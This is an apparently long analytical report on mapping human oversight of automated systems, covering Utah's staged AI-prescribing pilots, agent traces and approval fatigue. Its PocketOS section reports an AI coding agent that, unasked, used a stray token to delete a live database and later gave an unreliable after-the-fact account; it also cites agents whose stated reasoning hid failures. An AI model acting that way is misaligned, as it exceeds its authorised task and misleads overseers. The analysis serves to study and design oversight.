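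The argument about legitimacy rests more on examples than on measurement. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score at sentencing, partly because they could disregard it, although the defendant could not examine how the company calculated it. Similarly, the British employers believed their recruitment tools only supported decisions, mainly because they thought people were meaningfully involved, according to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*. These cases show that human oversight can reassure institutions without good reason, but not that the institutions would have given up their tools if they had not been reassured.

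Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then be able to review the plan and approve or reject it.

### What defenders of oversight reply

Defenders of human oversight accept that it often fails, but blame how organisations set it up. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, examined common misconceptions about oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In a later checklist, EDPS (2026) said that the effectiveness of oversight "depends significantly on how it is designed", and called for documented procedures, training and technical safeguards that become stricter as the risk rises. The academic article *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* similarly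 warns that oversight without substance may leave people worse off.

Another reason to keep a person in the process is that an official who has to defend a refusal gives the applicant someone to question, regardless of how many errors that official catches. Ziaie Moayyed told New Canadian Media that court challenges to visa refusals succeed only because "a human being has to look at the application" and justify the result. Green's experiments do not address this benefit, although an official who spends two minutes on a file may have little to say in defence of the refusal.

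Green and the EDPS disagree mainly about what an agency must prove before it relies on human oversight. Green would give an agency no credit for oversight until it has shown that the oversight works. The EDPS approach allows an agency to go ahead with a well-designed process if it documents and supports that process properly. Green's position is stronger where a tool can cause serious harm that is hard to undo. For a tool that can only approve applications, such as the one for study permits, requiring full proof in advance could delay thousands of people for a small gain in safety.

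Either position would require changes to the forms. In the Employment Insurance assessment, the department earned two mitigation points because staff could override the system and one because it logged overrides. It would have earned all three even if nobody had ever overridden anything. Under Green's approach, the department would not earn these points until it had tested whether its officers notice wrong outputs. Before any scoring, it would also have to answer a question about whether it should close claims this way at all. The EDPS approach would require the department to describe its random spot checks more fully. The published assessment does not state how many files officers check, what they look at, or what happens to the other closed files when they find a mistake.

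## Utah's AI prescribing pilot: human review that loosens in stages

Canada's questionnaire sets a system's safeguards before launch, whereas Utah lets a company reduce human review as its software builds up a record. A pipeline map made at launch will therefore become out of date. On 5 October 2026 the state launched a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health diagnoses acne and writes new prescriptions for it. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews every decision after the fact up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

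The AI may treat only mild acne in adults, and only with drugs applied to the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* (FAQ), the AI cannot order pills or hormones, and fixed rules called hard stops block patients or send them to a physician if they are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or have severe acne.

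### Where the prescription overtakes the physician

Bruce's patient counts and the state's published conditions for advancing together give this map:

| Map version | Patients | Before the prescription reaches the pharmacy | When a physician judges the case | What ends this version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 100 | The AI diagnoses, checks the hard stops and proposes a drug; a physician approves it | Before the effect | The 100th patient, at least 95% agreement with physicians, no missed hard stop, and a successful application to advance |
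| 2 | 101 to 500 | The AI diagnoses, checks the hard stops and sends the prescription | Afterwards, for every patient | The 500th patient |
| 3 | From 501 | As in version 2 | Afterwards for patients in the sample, never for most others | The end of the agreement |

The point of effect is the same in all three versions, but physician review moves from before it to after it. In version 2, a patient may have used a cream for several days before a physician reads the file, so all 400 prescriptions are unreviewed effects even though a physician eventually reads each one. In version 3, if Nolla treated 1,000 patients in a month and physicians read 10% of the files, no physician would have considered the diagnoses of the other 900 patients.

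A pharmacist still handles each prescription and can question it, because the state requires every prescribing company to give pharmacists a direct line to a licensed professional. But a pharmacist who sees only a drug, a dose and a name can catch an interaction or an allergy but can't tell whether the patient has acne. The map should therefore mark the pharmacy as a human checkpoint for the drug but not for the diagnosis.

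The published accounts of the stages also differ. According to the FAQ, two physicians independently approve each prescription in the first stage, the agreement test covers "hundreds of cases", and the final monthly sample covers at least 10% of prescriptions. The FAQ describes Nolla's pilot together with one for physical therapy, so it may describe a general model. The binding version is the company's safety protocol. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) incorporates it as Schedule B, and any change must be in writing and signed by every party. A map should cite that schedule and the date of its latest amendment.

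Nolla's 12 months begin when it has made the tool available and told the state so in writing, which need not be the day of the launch announcement. After a critical failure, a data breach or a severe adverse event, a company must notify the state within 24 hours and return to full physician review. Two patients treated a day apart could therefore fall under different rules, so each patient's trace has to record which versions of the map and the software were in force.

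### What a clean record proves

Even if physicians find no serious error in the first 100 patients, the true error rate could be above zero, because a rare error may not have come up yet. If every prescription has the same chance *p* of a serious error, and errors are independent, the chance of *n* clean cases in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%.

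Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives an upper bound on *p* of 3% after 100 clean cases and 0.6% after 500.

A bound of 3% is weak evidence for removing a checkpoint. A tool that made a serious error in one case in 100 would have a 37% chance of finishing the first stage with a clean record. Nolla needs the evidence at patient 100, when physicians begin reviewing prescriptions after they are issued, but it has only the 3% bound then. It gets the 0.6% bound only after another 400 people have received prescriptions that no physician approved beforehand. At a 3% error rate, about 12 of them would have been harmed or put at risk.

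The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every serious error. If they catch only half, a clean record means only that the rate of *noticed* errors is probably below 3/*n*, and the bound on the true rate doubles:

| Cases with no serious error found | Upper bound if reviewers catch every error | Upper bound if they catch half |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 6% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.2% |
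| 1,250 | 0.24% | 0.48% |

A second physician helps if the two miss different errors. Two reviewers who each independently catch half the errors would together catch three-quarters and bring the bound after 100 cases down to 4%. But some errors are invisible to both. If a patient does not yet know that she is pregnant and answers "no", neither the AI nor anyone who reads her answers can see that a hard stop should have applied.

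The state's own tests have similar limits. Agreement of 95% allows five disagreements in 100 cases, and with that result the true disagreement rate could be as high as 10%. Some of those disagreements may be trivial, and in some the AI may be right. "No missed hard stops" sounds stricter, but its strength depends on how many patients should have triggered one. If only ten of the first 100 did, and the software caught all ten, the upper bound on its miss rate is still 26%. (With so few cases the rule of three is too rough and gives 30%.)

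Later patients may also differ from earlier ones. Suppose the AI makes a serious error in 20% of patients who already use another prescription skin treatment, and in no others. If five of the first 500 patients belong to this group, there is a 33% chance that the AI makes no serious error in any of them, and Nolla would report 500 cases without one. If the group later grows to a tenth of all patients, the overall error rate rises to 2%, more than three times the supposed upper bound, even though the software hasn't changed.

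### Doctronic's thresholds and its results so far

In Utah's first prescribing pilot, Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions but cannot start a new drug or change a dose. The pilot's contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), has signatures from October 2025 despite being titled a draft. Physicians were to review renewals before they were issued for the first 250 patients and afterward for the next 1,000, then check 5–10% of renewals each month. The contract named measures for each phase, such as the rate of agreement with physicians, but set no numerical targets for them.

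The permitted drugs ranged from allergy tablets to the blood thinner apixaban. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives the number as 191, so 250 patients would have meant an average of little more than one per drug. In principle, good results mostly from allergy tablets could have ended advance review for blood thinners. The state has since changed the rule so that each group of medications advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the state's approval. It also removed two drugs from the list: butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

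This is an improvement because each group must now meet its own 1.2% bound. It also means that Doctronic needs a separate map for each group, since on the same day one patient's blood pressure tablets might go straight to the pharmacy while another's antidepressants wait for a physician. The unit of counting also matters. The original contract counted patients, while the FAQ gives the old threshold as 250 prescriptions. Someone who renews three drugs counts once under the first rule and three times under the second, even though those renewals are not independent tests.

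In its proposal, Doctronic promises to feed clinical outcomes back into the AI's training. This adds a further difficulty, because each retrained model is in effect a new one. If a company replaced its model after patient 300, the new version would have only 200 clean cases by patient 500, for an upper bound of 1.5%.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, gives results after about three months of operation, when the pilot was still in its first phase. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, and the company rated its disagreements with physicians between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers found weaknesses that a determined user might exploit, although state officials thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The state did not yet have robust evidence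 of benefits. Because the update omits the number of renewals, readers cannot use the absence of reported serious incidents to calculate an upper bound on their rate.

Before the pilot had produced any results, Deseret News (2026) repeated Doctronic's statement that its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time. According to the proposal, this figure comes from a study of 500 urgent-care video consultations, co-written by Doctronic's chief executive. Treatment plans matched in 99.2% of cases and the leading diagnosis in 81%. Those patients had new complaints, so the study is poor evidence about whether someone should stay on a drug they have taken for years.

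### Who answers for a prescription

Doctronic sends every prescription under the licence of a physician, the prescriber of record, who is formally its owner. According to the FAQ, the licensing standards for these professionals are "untouched". That is hard to reconcile with Doctronic's contract, in which the state's licensing division agrees not to enforce several rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against a physician who relies on the AI, serves solely as the named prescriber and has no direct contact with the patient. The physician named on a renewal may therefore never have seen the case, and the division has promised not to discipline them for it. A map of the pipeline that listed this physician as the owner would be formally correct but would give a patient little help.

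The company is the better candidate to hold liable. Patients can still sue, and Nolla may not use its terms of service to exclude liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output. Companies must also either carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI or insure themselves. However, a patient who sues will need evidence. Doctronic promised to log every decision point for review, but its contract exempts the AI from a telehealth rule on keeping medical records and giving patients access to them.

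A patient can stop a single prescription by asking for a physician at any time, and a pharmacist can stop one by sending the order back. The state can end a whole pilot at any time and for any reason. The board that licenses Utah's physicians learned in April 2026 that it does not have that power.

### The medical board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state on 20 April to recommend suspending Doctronic's pilot immediately. It had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. The board argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, because someone has to adjust doses, look for side effects and new interactions, and check that the drug still works. It warned that without these checks, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. In *AI starts autonomously writing prescription refills in Utah*, Robert Steinbrook of the watchdog Public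 Citizen calls the pilot "a dangerous first step toward more autonomous medical practice".

Officials refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) points out that a physician was still approving every renewal, that the AI screens for side effects and interactions in all phases, and that the board's role is advisory. The physician's approval answers any worry about patients at that moment, but not the board's argument about reassessment, which applies most strongly to the last phase, when physicians see at most a tenth of renewals. The board has since set up a working group that comments on proposals before the state approves them.

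Supporters compare the AI with the care people can get now. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of Utah's counties lack primary care physicians in at least part of the county, and physicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If so, some patients would get more questions from the software than from their own doctor. The state also presents the pilots as a way to collect evidence before it changes the law permanently. That argument holds only if the stages are large enough to produce the evidence. State officials acknowledge that starting a treatment carries more responsibility than renewing one, yet by Bruce's figures Nolla's first stage is less than half the size of Doctronic's. Nolla's drugs are milder, which may justify the difference, but the smaller sample will still provide weaker evidence.

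On 24 November 2026 the state office posted a draft bill that could lead to permanent rules. It defines meaningful review as a licensed provider's evaluation of "the specific output for the specific individual" before the output reaches the patient. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) lists checks that would not count, such as those done on only a sample or after the output has reached the patient. The draft would also let patients sue whoever controls a system that acts before a clinician's review, as if that party were a health care provider. If several parties control the system, a patient could recover the full amount from any one of them. Under the draft's definitions, Nolla's AI would be an assistive tool for its first 100 patients. From the 101st on, it would belong to a class that may operate in Utah only under a special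 agreement with the state.

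## The PocketOS deletion: documenting AI agents that choose their own steps

In Utah's pilots, the point at which a physician reviews the AI's work changes, but the AI's own steps stay in the order its designers chose. An AI agent has no fixed order of steps, because a language model picks each action based on the result of the last one. The agent can also act outside the conversation by editing files, running commands and sending instructions to other companies' services. The person who assigns a task knows the goal and perhaps the tools, but not which steps the agent will take.

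On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that provides car-rental businesses with software for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. Most of the public record comes from a post on X by the company's founder, Jer Crane, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, and a post by Mahmoud Abdelwahab on the blog of Railway, the company's hosting provider, titled *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The two accounts agree on the command that deleted the database but differ on many of the circumstances.

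### One request and four companies

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS had given it a routine task in staging, a version of the software where developers test changes before customers see them. According to Crane, the agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage on Railway's servers. This required an API token, a string of characters that authorizes one program to send commands to another. The agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway also accepted it for the deletion. The deletion took nine seconds and erased the live database, which was stored on the volume.

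On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored its database from a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Some of the newest customers were missing from the restored database, but the payment system kept billing them. On Sunday, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026).

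| Step | Carried out by | What made it possible | Who controlled that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start a task in staging | PocketOS | Access to code and a terminal | PocketOS |
| Pick up the token | Agent | The token sat in a file the agent could open | PocketOS, which stored it there; Cursor, whose software gave the agent access to files |
| Request the deletion | Agent | The token covered the whole Railway account | PocketOS, which created it; Railway, which designed the choices |
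| Delete the volume | Railway's API | The API ran deletions at once and asked for no confirmation | Railway |
| Remove the backups from view | Railway's API | Deleting a volume also deleted the backups attached to it | Railway |
| Hand over cars without bookings (point of effect) | Rental businesses | PocketOS had no recent copy of its own | PocketOS |

No person judged anything between the first row and the last.

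Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replied that they could. A token can cover an account, a workspace or a single project, down to one environment within it, and PocketOS's token had the widest setting. He conceded that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest path produced more access than the work required. On environments and resources, then, Crane seems to have been wrong. On operations he may have been right, since the three kinds of token that Abdelwahab describes differ in how much they cover, and none of them is for changing domains without also being able to delete a volume. (A separate login method for outside apps does offer finer permissions.)

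There was similar confusion about the backups. Crane quoted Railway's documentation, "wiping a volume deletes all backups", and concluded that his were gone. Abdelwahab explained that Railway also keeps off-site disaster backups for every customer, and that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. But more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway had not told PocketOS whether recovery was possible. Crane later told ABC News that Railway's chief executive restored the data within 30 minutes of finding out, although Crane's post records a reply from the chief executive in the first public thread. If the two companies had agreed beforehand who was responsible for recovery, PocketOS might have had its data back before the first customer arrived on Saturday.

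### Who answered for what

Crane blamed Cursor for advertising safeguards that did not work and Railway for its tokens, API and backups. Many people online blamed Crane, as Baba Aissa (2026) reported in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »*. Railway changed its API to delay deletions by 48 hours, as its dashboard already did, and promised to review how customers choose a token's access. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). The AI Incident Database's page on *Cursor* lists the company as the developer in the incident.

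No document showed how the parts controlled by PocketOS, Railway and Cursor fitted together. PocketOS stored the token without knowing what it could do. Railway knew that, but didn't know an agent could open the file where the token was kept. Cursor's documentation, as Crane quotes it, describes guardrails that "can stop shell executions or tool calls" that might destroy a production environment. This wording leaves unclear whether a customer has to switch the guardrails on, and Crane's post does not say whether PocketOS had done so or whether the agent had to ask a person before running a command. A map would have had to record both, and without that information it is hard to tell whether a safeguard failed or was never in place.

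Crane says that the agent worked under written rules. The rule it later cited prohibited destructive *git* commands unless the user asked for them. Git is a tool for tracking versions of code, and a request to a hosting company is not a git command, so the rule, read literally, did not cover what happened. A careful developer would have understood its spirit, and Crane complains that the agent should have too. He rightly concludes that instructions to a model are advisory and that the token system and the API have to enforce the limits.

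### Why nobody can list the steps in advance

Michigan's logic trees and the council's three benefit systems could send a case down a limited number of paths, and a patient person could have drawn them all. An agent that has ten tools and takes twelve actions can follow 10¹², or a trillion, possible sequences. That figure is too low if one of the tools is a terminal, because it counts the terminal as a single option when a terminal accepts any command.

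Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that developers design agents specifically to handle tasks without step-by-step instructions. Nobody can therefore list every sequence of actions or every failure beforehand. Testing does not solve this problem, because thorough tests of multi-step behaviour cost more than most organisations that use agents can afford.

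Approving an agent's plan in advance offers only limited protection. Some coding tools, including Cursor, have a mode in which the agent proposes a plan and waits for approval before changing anything. PocketOS's developers could have approved a sensible plan for the staging task, but it would not have mentioned deleting a volume, because the agent came up with that step only after it hit the credential problem.

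### Mapping what the agent can reach

Someone can list in advance everything the agent can access. PocketOS could have found out that a deletion was possible, even though it could not have predicted that one would happen.

The list of what an agent can reach starts with whatever it can open or run when a task begins. Someone then searches those places for passwords and tokens, checks what each one permits, and adds everything it opens to the list. The new places may hold more credentials, so the search is repeated until it adds nothing to the list. At PocketOS, the starting list would have been the code, the terminal and the staging environment. The first search would have found the domain token, which gave access to the whole Railway account. A second search might have found access to other services, because hosting accounts often store passwords for them.

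A map drawn up on 23 April might have looked like this. The owners and the approvals are invented.

| What the agent can use | What it reaches | Worst effect | Can anyone undo it? | Approval needed | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code files | PocketOS's source code | Broken or lost code | Yes, from earlier versions | None | Lead developer |
| Staging credentials | Test data | Lost test data | Yes, by reloading it | None | Lead developer |
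| Terminal | Every file and token on the machine | Whatever those tokens allow | Depends on the token | Before any command that changes an outside service | Lead developer |
| Domain token | Everything in the Railway account | Loss of the live database | Not if the agent uses the API | Before every deletion, or take the token off the machine | Founder |

The last row would have justified the effort of filling in the other three, but it is also the easiest to get wrong. PocketOS believed the token was for domains, so it would have written "worst effect: website unreachable". Whoever fills in the row has to check the token's permissions with the host, or try something harmless that the token should not allow, such as listing the projects in another workspace.

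The column on undoing matters because a person who deleted a volume on Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, while a program that deleted one through the API had no such period. A map with one entry for "delete volume" would have hidden this difference. Abdelwahab recommends a newer route for agents, a server with a fixed set of tools and short-lived access to projects that the user selects, and writes that an agent cannot "go rogue" there. That claim is too strong because, although the server limits which operations are available, an agent that also has a terminal and finds an old token on the disk can bypass the server, which is roughly what happened in April.

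Approvals need the same scrutiny as permissions. The map should record whether the company only instructs the agent to ask first or has a system that blocks the action until it gets an answer. Crane wants confirmations that an agent cannot complete itself, such as those sent by text message or email. An agent could complete a confirmation that only requires typing the volume's name into a box.

Such a map goes out of date whenever someone saves a new token to the machine. People don't usually think of saving a token as a change to an AI system, so the search for credentials has to run on a schedule.

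### What a trace should record

The map shows what an agent could have done, and the trace shows what it did. Every run needs an identifier, and every step a number, a time and the version of the model and software in use. For the deletion at PocketOS, the other entries would have been these:

| Entry | In this case | What an investigator learns |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in force | A routine task in staging | Whether anyone had asked for the action |
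| Tool and exact input | A terminal command asking Railway to delete one volume | What the agent did |
| Credential and its permissions | A token for domains, with access to the whole account | Why the request succeeded |
| Target | The volume that held the live database | Whose data was at stake |
| Result | Volume deleted, backups no longer visible | What changed |
| Approval | None at Railway's end | Who could have stopped it, and what they saw |
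| Agent's stated reason | To fix a credential mismatch | A claim to compare with the other entries |

The trace should name the credential without copying the secret itself, because otherwise the log becomes another file that contains a token. The company also has to keep the log where the agent cannot change it.

The agent's stated reason belongs in its own row because it is the least reliable entry. After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it and received what he calls a confession, which newspapers quoted widely. It listed the principles the agent had violated and said the agent had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* notes that models generate such text from patterns in their training data and the current conversation, and can produce apologetic answers to please an upset user. The agent may have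 made that guess, or it may have composed a plausible explanation afterwards from the same facts that Crane had.

Reasoning recorded before the action would be better evidence, though still not proof. Mitchell and colleagues cite research where agents' stated reasoning did not reflect what drove their actions, and other work where agents' reports concealed failures. They suggest that auditors compare an agent's summary of a run with the raw log of its actions. At PocketOS, the raw log would have included the request to Railway, which both companies quote identically and nobody disputes.

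### Finding the step that went wrong

Even when a trace is complete, someone has to read it, and that is slow for long runs. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured how slow it is and whether language models could do it instead. They collected failed runs from 127 teams of agents that divide a task among themselves. One was Magentic-One, a carefully built team of five agents that do tasks such as browsing the web and reading files. An algorithm assembled the other 126. All had failed at questions that require looking things up and working through several stages.

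They call an agent's action at one step of a failed run a *decisive error* if the run would have succeeded had that action been correct and the rest of the run proceeded correctly from there. A run can contain several decisive errors, and the earliest counts as the cause of the failure. Three experts took about 84 hours in total, or 27 minutes per failure, to apply this definition to 184 failures, and each was unsure about between 15% and 30% of the answers.

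The researchers then tested three ways of having language models find the error in the logs. The model read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it reported a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half of the log it judged to contain the error until one step remained. Reading the whole log was most accurate for identifying the agent at fault (53.5%), while going step by step was most accurate for identifying the step where the error occurred (14.2%).

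Those averages cover both kinds of system, with and without the correct answer to the original question. Averaged the same way, random guessing would name the right agent about 21% of the time and the right step about 12% of the time. The models were therefore better than guessing at identifying the agent at fault, but only slightly better at identifying the step. In the runs of the algorithm-built teams, without the correct answer, the step-by-step method named the right step less often than guessing would (15.3% against 19.1%).

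Accuracy at identifying the step where the error occurred fell as logs got longer, and was close to zero in Magentic-One's longest logs, which ran from 93 to 130 steps. If any answer within five steps of the error counts as correct, reading the whole log at once succeeds 43% of the time on that system. Zhang and colleagues used models from 2024 and early 2025, chiefly GPT-4o, and today's models may well do better. Still, these results are a good reason to use logs with known errors to test any tool meant to find the cause of a failure.

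The results were more useful in aggregate. Across all of Magentic-One's failures, each of the three methods agreed with the experts on which agent was most often at fault. Automated analysis of many traces may therefore help a company decide which component to repair first, even when it cannot trust the result for any single trace. It is less help to a customer who wants to know what happened to their own booking, because that requires a reliable result for one trace.

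The PocketOS run would have been an easy case by comparison, since the request that deleted the data is unmistakable. But only an action inside the run can count as a decisive error, so the error would be the agent's decision to delete a volume, or whatever earlier action led to it. Creating the token, saving it in a file and designing an API with no delay all happened before the run began, and correcting any one of them would probably have saved the data too. Those decisions would appear only in a permission map, if they were recorded at all, so an investigator who has only the trace will tend to blame the agent.

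### What developers publish

A company that wants to draw such a map depends partly on what the agent's developer discloses. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for 45 facts about each of 30 widely used agents, using public documents up to the end of 2025 and corrections from the developers. Eight of the 45 concern safety and evaluation, and 135 of the 240 entries for those eight are empty. The share missing was highest for business platforms (66%) and lowest for chat assistants (44%).

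Only four of the agents had a system card for the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The others relied on documents about the underlying model, or had none. Model documents again cover a component but not its connections, because developers run a model's safety tests without the tools, memory and permissions that turn it into an agent.

The entries on control are the most relevant to a map. Twenty agents had a documented way to pause or stop them, but four that act on their own did not. On some business platforms, the only options are to stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment. Ten agents offered detailed traces of their actions, and six gave only a summary of their reasoning. For many business platforms, Staufer and colleagues could not tell whether customers can monitor individual runs. Three developer tools asked for confirmation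 before editing files or running commands, while four browser agents asked only before risky steps such as payments.

An empty entry does not prove that a safeguard is missing, because the researchers ran no tests of their own and only four of the 30 developers sent substantive comments. The difference between an undocumented safeguard and a missing one matters less to customers than it might seem, because an undocumented stop button is of little use to them in an emergency.

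Even with better disclosure, the customer would still have work to do. HubSpot's Breeze, a tool for building business agents, requires approval for actions by default, but agents that start automatically can run without it, so whether approval is required depends on how the customer sets up the agent. Staufer and colleagues describe the result as a joint product in which neither the platform nor the customer can fully see the other's part. In the PocketOS case, the token was in one of the company's files, so no index of products could have listed it.

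### How many approvals a person can give

Singapore's 2026 governance framework for agentic AI relies on human checkpoints. A separate document, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), describes how such checkpoints now work on the main agent platforms. The agent pauses before a consequential action, presents the relevant information to a person, and resumes only after the person makes an explicit decision, which the system records. On Amazon's platform, for example, the person can approve the proposed action or take it over and change its details first.

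Railway could very likely have prevented the PocketOS deletion with a checkpoint of this kind, by first asking a person to confirm it and naming the live database in the question.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that repeated approval requests weaken human oversight. An agent's user has to pursue a goal while also supervising the software that pursues it, and after clicking through many requests, stops noticing what they say. Experienced developers start to assume that an agent will follow its plan. People who rarely do the underlying work lose the skill to judge it, so that, in the paper's phrase, "oversight degrades the overseer". If developers train agents on users' approvals, tired users who accept whatever reads smoothly may also reward agents for producing confident summaries that are easy to skim.

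Their paper is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from older kinds of automation or from developers' reports about themselves. They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already running. They seem right about the difficulty, but their answer does not show how quickly approvers tire or how much they miss.

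*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats the worry as a problem of allocation. It compares a reviewer who gets five requests with one who gets hundreds, and argues that the second arrangement can be less safe despite involving more oversight. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an agent takes 300 actions in a day and one is harmful. A reviewer who sees all 300 gets tired and notices a harmful action only 40% of the time. A reviewer who sees five notices it 95% of the time, provided the filter that chose the five included it. If the filter picks out 80% of harmful actions, the chance of stopping this one is 0.80 × 0.95, or 76%. If it picks out less than about 42% (0.40 ÷ 0.95), the company would do better to send all 300 actions to the tired reviewer.

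So the argument for fewer approvals depends on the filter, and filters can fail in predictable ways. A filter modelled on PocketOS's rule about git commands would have let the deletion through, but one that flagged any request to delete something on an outside service would have caught it. Attackers can also target the reviewer. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Google DeepMind expects attacks designed to wear approvers out or to show them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions.

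The two positions are closer than they seem, because Mitchell and colleagues do not want to abolish checkpoints. They propose fixing in advance what an agent may do alone, grouping related actions so that a person can review them together, and barring anyone who would benefit from an approval from granting it. They would also plant known errors among the requests to see whether approvers notice, though they warn that managers could misuse this form of workplace surveillance. They object to counting a checkpoint as a safeguard just because it exists. An entry in the map that says only "approval required" is therefore incomplete. It should also give the number of requests the approver gets in a day, the time spent on each, and the share refused. If the refusal rate falls towards zero, the agent may have improved or the approver may have stopped reading, and planting errors is one of the few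 ways to find out which.

### Responsibility in teams of agents

Human approvers have more to review when several agents work together. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for when agents together do more than human reviewers can keep up with, which can happen unnoticed long before any particular failure gets through. An obvious response is to have agents check one another.

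Agents that check one another can still miss problems. Mitchell and colleagues note that a team can fail because one agent does not pass on information that another needs, or because the other does not ask for it. Checking could break down in the same way. Suppose one agent writes a change to a booking system, a second tests it and a third releases it. If all three have the same instruction to look for problems, the second may test only whether the code runs, and the third may treat the passed test as proof that the change is safe. No agent has checked whether the change deletes customer data. Assigning that check to one agent would prevent this omission, although the agent could still do it badly.

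This gap resembles the one between the companies in the PocketOS case, where each could assume that another was responsible for a safeguard, and the remedy is similar. A map of an agent team should state which agent checks what and which hand-offs it covers. It should also name a human owner for each agent, including any that only checks the others, with the power to revoke its permissions. Otherwise, the customer may have no one to contact even if the division of labour between agents is clear.

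## Drawing real workflows: the Fabric repository and the Dagstuhl oversight template

Companies that want to map a system before anything goes wrong have few real examples to copy. Michigan's process became public only after years of litigation, and government forms contain what each department chose to write about itself. For *Documenting Deployment with Fabric*, Jorgensen, Brogle and colleagues (2025) interviewed people who build or run AI systems and drew each workflow with them. Their public repository, Fabric, began with flowcharts of 20 systems in active use.

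### Drawing with the people who run the system

Over five months the researchers sent more than 80 invitations and also wrote to mailing lists. Each online interview lasted about 45 minutes. Usually one researcher asked questions while another drew a diagram, which the practitioner corrected as they talked. The researchers then tidied the diagram, wrote a summary and sent it to the practitioner for approval.

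They took their first ideas from a standard notation for software design, but chose decision flowcharts because these show branches and loops. Their worked example is an imaginary social media platform where a model judges whether a post breaks the rules and gives a confidence score. If the score is above a threshold, the platform removes the post without human review. If it is below, a moderator reviews the post, and a second moderator must check any decision to remove it before the platform takes it down.

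Drawing the workflows also changed how the practitioners understood their own systems. Some did not realise until midway through the interview that their system contained more than one model. Someone filling in a form alone might have described only one.

The interview questions covered who makes the final decision, whether users can override an output, and which rules apply. They did not cover how many cases take each branch, who is accountable for each step, or what record is kept of each case.

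### Four levels of human oversight

Jorgensen and colleagues had expected three kinds of system: those that are fully automated, those where a person can change the output, and those where a person can only accept or reject it. The interviews led them to four levels instead, based on whether and how a person can affect the final output.

| Level | What happens to the AI's output | Systems | Example |
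|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous AI | It is the final output | 4 | A tool that blurs people in street photographs |
| Conditionally autonomous AI | It can be the final output, but a person decides if it fails a check | 4 | A tool that refuses some insurance claims and sends the rest to an analyst |
| Human-approved AI | A person accepts or rejects it, or changes the input and tries again | 5 | A loan recommendation that goes to credit officers |
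| Human-led with AI assistance | A person can use it in a larger piece of work | 7 | A flag on a CT scan that a radiologist considers when writing a report |

The researchers also recorded what they call institutional oversight, the rules and practices around a system, which range from a developer's ad hoc choice to regulation. All four autonomous systems fell under regulation. Jorgensen and colleagues find this notable because it suggests that the systems with the least human oversight may be among the riskier ones.

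With so few systems, this pattern could easily be a coincidence. Nine of the other 16 entries in the repository also list a regulation, so four systems picked at random would all be regulated about 15% of the time. Regulation is also a poor substitute for a person who looks at the output. Data protection law is the only regulation listed for one of the four, a physiotherapy tool, and a company can comply with that law and still give someone the wrong risk score.

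### A checked model that feeds an unchecked one

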